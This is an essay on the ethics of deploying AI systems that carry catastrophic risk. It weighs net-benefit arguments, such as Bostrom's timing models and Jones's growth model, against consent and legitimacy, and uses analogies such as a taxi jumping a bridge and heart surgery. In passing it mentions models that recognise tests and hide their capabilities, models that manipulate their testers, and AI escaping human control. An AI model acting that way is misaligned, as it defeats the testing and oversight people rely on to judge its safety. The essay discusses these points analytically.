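# Net benefit and procedural legitimacy as justifications for deploying risky AI

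## Two ways to justify releasing a dangerous AI system

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and each mostly decides for itself when to release a new one. Several of their leaders say that such systems could escape human control and affect everyone alive. A company that goes ahead anyway can defend its decision in two ways. It can argue that the likely good outweighs the likely harm, or that the right people made the decision in the right way, for instance by asking those at risk or submitting the plan to outside reviewers. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors have long debated both kinds of justification, mostly for governments, medical experiments and large engineering projects.

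### The taxi and the bridge

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse.

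Whether the gamble is worth taking is a separate question from who may take it. This gamble clearly isn't worth taking. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death takes away about five months of life on average, far more than the five minutes gained. But the driver behaves well in asking the people whose lives he would be risking.

Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Häggström finds three differences from the taxi case. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of disaster. The stakes are far larger on both sides, since a useful AI model can do much more good than saving five minutes but puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Altman had also asked few or none of those people for permission. Häggström argues that all three differences give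 Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

The size of the stakes supports that conclusion less than he suggests. Larger stakes raise the possible benefit as well as the possible loss, and someone who expects AI to cure major diseases may think the ratio of benefit to loss is much better than it was on the bridge. The objection about missing permission holds whatever the ratio is. OpenAI later released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the release was justified, just as landing safely across the canal would not have shown that the driver was right to jump.

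The danger at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a global disaster, up to human extinction. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) sorts the usual scenarios into two groups. In one, an AI system improves itself until it controls people. In the other, a hostile state or criminals use AI to do enormous damage, for example by creating and spreading a deadly disease.

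The missing probability makes this a case of deep uncertainty, in which people have no agreed or well-founded probabilities and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. Insurers can price the risk of car crashes because they have records of many past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than any before them. Testing before release only partly fills this gap because, as Häggström points out, no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter in use, and a model that can recognise a test may hide its capabilities.

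### Benefit and legitimacy

The aggregate benefit argument is that an act is justified because its expected benefits, summed over everyone, exceed its expected harms. To calculate an expected value, one multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Häggström calculates the expected harm of a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 8,000 deaths. If lives were all that counted, the release would be justified if it saved more than 8,000 lives in expectation. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected harm is 80 million deaths, so the benefit would have to be ten thousand times larger. The result depends heavily on the probability, and experts' estimates of it differ widely. Häggström also distrusts the calculation when the probability is very small, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying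 a tiny chance by an enormous loss. He declines to say how large a benefit would make the risk worth taking.

Opponents of fast release also weigh benefits against risks. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers the claim that slowing AI research would forfeit extraordinary economic and social gains. He replies that medical breakthroughs that quickly doubled life expectancy would be worth little if they came with the risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to cure cancer a bit later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has formally modeled such comparisons. Bengio also objects to how the risks and profits are distributed. He calls AI risk an externality because everyone bears it while companies and wealthy investors pursue the profit.

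That complaint comes closer to procedural legitimacy, the standing a decision has because of who made it and how, whatever its outcome. Philosophers developed the idea of legitimacy mainly for states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense, in which a government is legitimate if people believe it is, from a normative sense, in which it has to meet some standard of justification. The normative sense is the relevant one here, because even millions of willing customers for an AI product would not settle whether the company may endanger other people.

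Of the views in that entry, John Simmons's fits the AI case most closely. Simmons, a philosopher in the tradition of John Locke, argues that a state is morally justified if having it is better than having no state, but that its legitimacy depends on whether its citizens have actually consented to it. By the same reasoning, a company could build something well worth having and still lack the right to impose its risks on people who never agreed to them.

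A standard made for states may not apply to AI companies, which don't pass laws or demand obedience. But they do engage in risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes a theory by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock in which costs that some people impose on others without their consent are a main reason to make decisions collectively. If they are right, extending the standard from governments to AI companies takes little further argument.

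### What a procedure might consist of

Individual consent is informed agreement by each person exposed, each of whom can refuse. It is most familiar from medicine, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes, a single patient with no expertise can veto an intervention, even against the will of many physicians. It works easily in the taxi, because three passengers can answer in a few seconds, but among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban on any project that affects many people, and that technological progress would stop. Any weaker requirement leaves some people exposed without their agreement.

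Buchanan and Tullock's theory explains why any solution to the problem involves a trade-off. The closer a voting rule comes to unanimity, the less likely it is that others will impose a burden on an unwilling person, but the more the group has to haggle, until it can hardly decide anything. They conclude that a self-interested person would choose a rule somewhere near majority voting.

Collective consent is authorisation by a group through a procedure such as a vote, and it binds those who disagree. Häggström falls back on it and asks for democratic approval of the companies' plans. A company might reply that people would surely agree if they understood the benefits. Kant and Rawls both took this general kind of hypothetical agreement seriously in their political philosophy, though under demanding conditions. Simmons objects that appealing to hypothetical agreement confuses justification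 with legitimation. The objection has some force against a company, because arguing that people would have good reason to agree amounts to arguing that the plan is good. That repeats the aggregate benefit argument, and nobody has yet been asked for their consent.

In an independent review, people with no stake in the release examine the evidence and can stop the release or demand changes. They are useful because they are competent and independent of the company. They do not represent the people exposed to the risk and need not be elected. If the company chooses the reviewers and has the final say, it gets advice, which may be good, but it still controls the whole decision.

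Accountability means that whoever decides must give reasons and answer for the results, for example through liability or loss of office. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study based on the judgements of 272 international experts, contrasts AI with other safety-critical industries, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability reduce risk. It finds that such mechanisms are "nascent or absent" for AI, which leaves vulnerable parties with little recourse. Even strong liability rules would not deter a company from risking human extinction, because no court or claimant would remain to hold it liable.

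The right to contest lets people who would bear a risk challenge the decision before a court or regulator that can reverse it. If the harm would be irreversible, they need that right before deployment, which includes both public release and use inside the company that built the system. Internal use counts because the danger may begin there. Testing a model requires running it, and Häggström observes that a model skilled at manipulation could manipulate its testers.

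### Where the two justifications overlap

People who justify a release by its net benefit can also support any of these procedures. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has good reason to want outside review, for example. Suppose a company's staff miss one dangerous flaw in ten, and outside reviewers also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if the reviewers rely on the same tests as the staff, they may miss the same flaws, and the second check adds little.

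The same reasoning has a long history in the theory of democracy. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, votes sincerely and judges independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Critics reply that real voters influence one another and share biases. It is also doubtful that most voters are more likely to be right than wrong on a technical matter such as the safety of an AI model. John Dewey argued that experts may know how to solve a problem but still need the public to tell them where the trouble is, and this argument applies better to AI.

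Others value a procedure for its own sake. Some appeal to liberty, arguing that people ought to have a share of control over the conditions that shape their lives, including the freedom to choose badly. Peter Singer appeals to equality. He argues that when people disagree about how to arrange something they share, anyone who insists on his own plan is in a sense claiming to be dictator, and that an equal vote is a fair compromise among these claims.

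If a company's forecasts were never wrong and it knew that its next release would do far more good than harm, people who value review and voting only for their results would have no reason to insist on them, but those who value them for the sake of liberty or equality would still think the company should ask for approval. Real companies' forecasts can be wrong, so in practice the two groups often want the same safeguards, for different reasons.

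Fairness alone is not enough for most people either. The philosopher David Estlund points out that a coin flip is perfectly fair. Nobody would want to decide whether to release a dangerous AI system that way, presumably because a good procedure should also tend to reach good decisions. The rules for medical experiments rest on consent, but they also require a review board to weigh the risks against the expected benefits before anyone asks a patient to sign.

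The disagreement is over whether enough benefit can make up for a missing procedure. A pure instrumentalist, who judges political arrangements only by their results, would say it always can. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object that reasoning from total benefit will convince only those who stand to gain. Their objection applies to AI even though extinction would kill everyone, because people start with different prospects. To get new medicines sooner, a dying patient may gladly accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

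At the other extreme, a pure proceduralist holds that only the process can make a decision legitimate. Emergencies are a hard case between these extremes. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter, writing about political power in general, ask whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. A defender of fast AI release could point to the people who die of disease every day while governments deliberate. But the condition about evidence is difficult to meet under deep uncertainty, when people cannot tell whether the AI is more dangerous than the diseases it might help cure.

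### Good odds, bad odds and permission

Changing the taxi story shows how the two questions combine. Suppose one passenger is bleeding badly, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner raises that passenger's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. The jump now saves 0.3 lives in expectation, against an expected loss of at most 0.04 lives from a 1% risk to the four people in the car.

| | With the passengers' permission | Without it |
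|---|---|---|
| Good odds | The passengers agree, and the driver jumps to save the bleeding passenger | The driver jumps to save the bleeding passenger and asks nobody |
| Bad odds | The passengers agree to a jump that saves five minutes | The driver jumps to save five minutes and asks nobody |

Hardly anyone would object to the emergency jump that the passengers approve, or defend the reckless one that they do not. People would disagree if the passengers freely agreed to risk their lives to save five minutes. The risk would still outweigh the benefit, but a believer in self-government may say that the passengers are entitled to make that mistake. Their permission does not cover the people on the ship below, who could be hit if the car falls. Similarly, one country's voters could not accept the risks of an AI system on behalf of the rest of the world.

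The driver who saves the bleeding passenger without asking is the test case for procedural legitimacy because he chose well. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence (2026)* discusses a real decision of this kind. The US Department of Defense wanted unrestricted access to the AI systems of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, for "any lawful purpose". The paper credits Anthropic for resisting, but argues that whether to use AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. Another executive, or the same one under more pressure, might decide differently.

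As of December 2026, companies mostly release the most capable AI systems without permission, and nobody can say with confidence whether the odds are good. People inside the companies have become more open about this. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, though the limits he proposed depended on coordination across the industry, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has acknowledged that AI could escape human control (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, 2026).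 Later that month both men took their warnings to world leaders (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic builds a technology that it considers potentially very dangerous. In a passage quoted in Lawfare, the company calls this "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front. This is an aggregate benefit argument that compares the company's conduct with what less careful rivals would do in its place. The argument could be correct and still leave open who authorised the bet. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei also asked for collective action, including regulation. Regulation could take part of the decision away from companies, but regulators would then face the driver's first question, with no reliable figure to replace his 1%.

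## Formal models that weigh benefits against catastrophe

Although nobody can measure the probability that a powerful AI system will kill everyone, we can calculate how high that probability would have to be to make launching the system a bad bet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates this threshold for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. His threshold is surprisingly high, and it depends mostly on how much longer he expects people to live if the launch succeeds.

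### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery, which he thinks is a better comparison than the critics' one to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient may live several more months, with a growing risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position because everyone alive is going to die, and about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

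He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. His simplest model then offers two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

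(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general form is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. With equal quality, the formula gives 97.1% again. If life after the launch were twice as good, the formula would give 98.6%.

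The threshold falls sharply if the medical gains are smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. A 97% threshold requires a gain 68 times as large, though even 20 extra years for everyone would be an extraordinary achievement.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom builds this in by assuming that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years is

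t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

years from now, or today if the result is negative. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. When research removes only a hundredth, it comes at about 69%, because another year of waiting would buy so little safety. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, since the work is soon done. The longest waits come from high starting risks combined with slow but useful research.

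Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
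| Life also twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns to longer life as well | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting, which gives less weight to a year of life the further off it is, modestly lengthens the waits because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. It affects the choice between launching now and never launching much more. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so launching now beats never launching only if the risk is below about 44%, less than half of the original threshold.

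A better quality of life has the opposite effect. If life after the launch is twice as good, the 44% rises to about 72%. The effect on timing is limited, however, because once the improvement is large enough, the chance of living to enjoy it matters most, and a safer launch raises that chance. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and the discount rate is still 3%, no improvement in quality could justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

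The last refinement accounts for how an extra year usually means more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function whose curvature, 0.26, comes from research in health economics. At zero curvature, a life twice as long is twice as valuable. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 is still fairly willing to take risks. They would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice their remaining lifespan, but would accept it if the prize were a little over two and a half times their remaining lifespan. With this curvature, the threshold for launching now instead of never is about 61%.

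Bostrom concludes that the refinements do not change his basic result. That is fair for the waiting times but less so for the threshold, which goes from 97% to 44%, 72% and 61% as the assumptions change. Even the cautious versions allow very risky launches. With all three refinements, someone who starts at a 50% risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

### Pausing once the system exists

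Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most tasks. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing about it, and could use it in their work. He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that.

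In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause before full deployment is 9.4 months. The best pause is 1.3 years at a starting risk of 50% and 2.2 years at 80%. If developers could also bring AGI forward, the best plan at either 20% or 50% would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years appear repeatedly in his results because he assumes that research slows down at those points. He gives sensible reasons to expect an early burst of progress but no measurements of its size or duration. If the burst never came, this reason to hurry towards AGI would mostly disappear.

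Another version adds safety tests. The developer initially considers the risk equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After every result, the developer updates the estimate and decides whether to launch or keep working. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and raise the risk slightly, because a developer who sees good results launches sooner.

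These tests are crude, and Bostrom says they usually could not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system cannot deliberately pass them, so it leaves out Häggström's worry that a model may recognise a test and hide its abilities. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

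Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off. The poor and the sick have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the sick and the old may not live to see a later launch. Extra weight for them therefore favours an earlier date, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. The result depends on who counts as badly off. If seventy years make a full life and further years add little, the young have the most to lose, and the best date moves considerably later. He rejects that premise, citing a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

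None of this is a recommendation to hurry or to pause, because nobody controls the date. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, driving the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or turning into a permanent ban. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since that ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses in his results.

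### What a delay costs

A company deciding whether to launch an AI system this year or next needs to estimate the benefit lost by waiting. That loss is much smaller than the total benefit of having AI rather than never having it, because most of the total will still be available a year later. People who defend fast release often cite the total, which is the right figure for choosing between launching and never launching.

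Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, illustrates the difference between the total benefit of superintelligence and the benefit lost through delay. Under the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all death on the day of its launch, all eight billion people would stand to benefit. A year's delay would deprive 62 million of them, or 0.8%, of that benefit.

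The 8,000 expected deaths that Häggström calculates for a one-in-a-million risk are about as many as now occur worldwide in 68 minutes, and the 80 million for a 1% risk are as many as occur in about fifteen months. So even if the launch would end all death, delaying it by up to fifteen months would be worthwhile if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the system would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the same reduction in risk would justify waiting almost thirteen years.

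Bostrom's timing models count the deaths that occur during a delay, but they overstate them in the short run. A constant yearly risk of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million out of eight billion. That is more than three times the yearly total implied by his own daily figure. The model applies the same death rate at all ages, whereas most real deaths happen in old age. With the real death rate, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the risk of catastrophe below which waiting is no longer worthwhile falls from about 19% to about 6%. This threshold would rise again over the decades as the people now alive grew older, but for a decision about the next few years, the correction favours waiting.

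Waiting also leaves people exposed to threats other than disease, such as nuclear and biological weapons. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers superintelligence as a defence against these other threats to human survival. In the model, waiting is better as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of surviving deployment by more than the other threats lower the chance of surviving that year. A high risk of nuclear war would therefore be a reason to deploy sooner. The argument requires an estimate of the other threats and a reason to think that the new system would reduce them.

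### A risk taken many times

Most of these calculations are for a single launch. Bostrom recognises that real deployment may be gradual and expects his reasoning to apply there too. But AI companies release new systems several times a year, and a risk that looks tolerable for one release can become very large over many.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström asks what happens if people accept a 2% risk at every release. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten releases and falls below 50% after about 35.

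Aaronson's bargain was for all the answers together, so his 2% makes more sense as a limit on the total risk of the whole series of releases. Divided equally over 35 releases, it would allow a risk of about 0.06% each, or one in 1,700. A company that compares the total benefit of AI with the risk of its next release alone can repeat the argument for each later release, and would count the same benefit 35 times over the series.

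Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. If systems of a given kind are either all safe or all dangerous, surviving the first few releases is evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But each new system is usually more capable than the last, which makes past survival weaker evidence.

### Growth without longer lives

Economic growth is the other great benefit that people expect from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for growth alone. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He made up the 1% for illustration.

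The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives while death would take more away. In his model, people should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here.

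How soon this happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With a more curved utility function (a curvature of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all under either utility function, because 10 divided by 2 is 5 and the multiple is already 6.

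In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at adoption. With a curvature of 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even immediate infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. This is because that much curvature limits how much well-being consumption can provide, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to the limit.

The tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, whereas extra wealth loses value as people get richer. Bostrom's result depends on the same tradeoff. His curvature of 0.26 applies to years of life and Jones's to consumption, so the two numbers are not comparable, but in both models longer lives justify very large risks. An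 AI company that could promise only faster growth would have a much weaker case.

Jones's model leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include it. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the computer code, which had settled on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases. A programming error can make the conclusions drawn from such models wrong, whatever their assumptions.

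### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper that also considers an impersonal view, which includes the value of future people whose existence depends on the choice. If humanity spreads into space, the number of future people could be vast. Each year of delay means that some of them never live, but that loss is a small fraction of what would be lost to extinction. If the future could last a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety would be worth a delay of ten million years. On this view, people should develop the technology as safely as they can and worry about speed afterwards.

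A little concern for future people is enough to change the best time to launch in Bostrom's newer model. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan for people now alive in his basic model is to launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. They can then expect 774 more years of life, an average that includes the chance of dying before the launch. If they waited until year 20, the risk would be 18% and they could expect 713 years. They could therefore nearly halve the risk of human extinction by giving up 8% of their expected remaining life. Anyone who cares even modestly about whether humanity continues would probably accept that trade.

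Jones found that concern for the future can also raise the tolerable risk. If the curvature is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't affect death rates, giving more weight to the future lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from about 30% to 91%. Every later generation would live longer, and under Jones's assumptions the population would also grow faster. But he compares using AI now with never using it. If people could use it later and more safely, future generations would still get nearly all of the benefit, and the argument for accepting a 91% risk would no longer hold.

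### Objections to the model and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom also published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, where many readers attacked it. One objected that the person-affecting view would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that this view is not his complete opinion. He compares it to one faction in a "moral parliament" and thinks it worth knowing how that faction would vote. He added that governments pay little attention to people who might live in the distant future. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic's argument is stronger, because even modest concern for future people makes a large difference to the optimal timing.

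Another reader objected that Bostrom had counted quality-adjusted life-years instead of what people want. The reader said that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch but said that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish for the world to continue to a separate analysis, which he has not written and may never write, and suggested that AI could help people understand the world better. Some people may not want to live for 1,400 years. The benefit in the model is worth much less to them, so they should accept much less risk to get it.

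Several readers asked about other ways to live longer. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and people who died in the meantime might be preserved at low temperatures and revived later. Bostrom examines a case in which death rates before the launch fall to the level he expects after it. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause would then grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years at a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, so his main results leave it out. In reply, he agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

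The most uncomfortable objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone exactly like a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, even though it is arguably the better of the two, since some people would survive and could have descendants.

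Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy under his assumptions. He said he had never offered it as an acceptable risk, and that the simple model leaves out much else that matters. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. The first is that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to go ahead. The second is that choosing victims at random would be fair in terms of people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) but very unequal in what then happens to them (ex post). Both reasons are plausible, but neither comes from the model, which counts only expected years of life.

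The surgery analogy has a similar limit. Bostrom says that a surgeon can give a patient the odds, but the patient presumably makes the final decision. A launch would expose eight billion people to the risk at once, including old people who might want to launch tomorrow and young people who would rather wait.

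## Philosophical arguments about imposing risk on others

Adding up everyone's expected years of life treats eight billion people as if they were one patient. A patient who accepts a dangerous operation to live longer gets any extra years himself. But if launching an AI system improves an old woman's prospects and worsens her grandson's, she cannot give him any of her gain.

Philosophers call this fact the separateness of persons. It underlies one of the best-known objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that utilitarians weigh all the benefits and burdens of an act as if a single being received them. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that they therefore draw no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for one's own benefit and imposing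 that risk on someone else for one's own benefit.

### The old and the young

Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence would add 20 years to every life, but that the launch has a 30% chance of killing everyone immediately. Each person can then expect to live 70% of the sum of their remaining years and the extra 20.

| Years left without a launch | Expected years with a launch | Change | Highest risk worth taking |
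|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.4 | +10.4 | 62.5% |
| 40 (the average person) | 42 | +2 | 33.3% |
| 70 | 63 | −7 | 22.2% |

Launching would add two years to the average person's life expectancy, so anyone who considers only the total years of life would launch. But everyone with more than about 47 years left would have a shorter life expectancy. A twenty-year-old with 70 years left would lose seven of them in expectation so that older people could live longer.

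Perhaps a twenty-year-old's complaint about a risky AI launch should count for more than that of a person with 12 years left, because she has had less of her life so far. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects this reasoning. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the ten-year-old has no stronger claim to it just for having lived less. That seems right, but neither patient risks dying before 30. If the launch fails, the twenty-year-old who objects to it dies at 20, while the person with 12 years left has already had most of a normal life.

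### Rights against risk

One way to protect the twenty-year-old is to give her a right that no total benefit can outweigh. Robert Nozick defended such rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he recognized that risk poses a problem for them. He asked how small a probability of harm would violate a right such as the right not to be killed.

If people have a right against any risk of harm, however small, almost everything is forbidden. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Driving to work puts pedestrians at risk, and so does repairing the road. Suppose a country's yearly road repairs send diverted lorries past the homes of ten million people, giving each person a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by one. About ten people will die, but the better roads save each of the ten million ten hours a year. For someone with 40 years left, the risk reduces life expectancy by 21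 minutes, far less than the ten hours saved. Hardly anyone wants to ban road repairs, yet a right against every risk would allow any one of the ten million to stop them.

Nozick considered banning risky acts, and also allowing them on condition that whoever causes harm compensates the victim. A ban would bring back the problem of paralysis, because almost every act carries some risk. Compensation works fairly well when a pedestrian is injured and badly when one is killed, and it would be impossible after human extinction because no one would be left to receive it.

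Alternatively, people might have a right only against risks above a certain size. A 1% chance of death is ten thousand times the risk from the road repairs, and slightly more than the average person's chance of dying from any cause this year. Any useful limit would rule out imposing a risk that large on strangers. But a fixed limit stays the same whatever the strangers get in return, and a dying man may want the AI company to exceed it.

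Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another and nearly all of them gain from being able to travel. Road repairs can meet it if the council varies the diversion routes, but not if it always sends the lorries past the same poor streets.

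An extinction risk looks fair in one respect, since it threatens everyone equally, but it involves little exchange of risks or benefits. A farmer in Malawi exposes AI companies to no comparable danger, and she gains from a launch only if the new medicines reach her. In the example with 20 extra years, the launch fails Hansson's test at a 30% risk because people with 70 years left would be better off without it. If success brought Bostrom's 1,400 years, even they would gain at any risk below 95%, and an objector would have to argue that the company shares the benefits unfairly. Hansson's test protects individuals from bad bargains, but almost any risk can look like a good bargain if the promised benefit is large enough.

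### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism rests on the idea that people should be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and objections from different people cannot be added together. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones, a technician, is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has an objection nearly as strong as his.

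Contractualists disagree about how to weigh an objection to a harm that is only possible. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects, so they multiply each harm by its probability. Ex post contractualists compare the outcomes they can foresee, even if they don't know who will suffer them. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses a case that favours each side.

In the first case, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could find the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which would harm you a tenth as much as the mine will harm one of the labourers. Ex ante, each labourer has a 1% chance of being injured, so his objection to leaving the mine there has only a tenth of the weight of your objection to finding it, and you may leave it. That seems wrong, because somebody is certain to step on the mine and it hardly matters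 that nobody knows who it will be.

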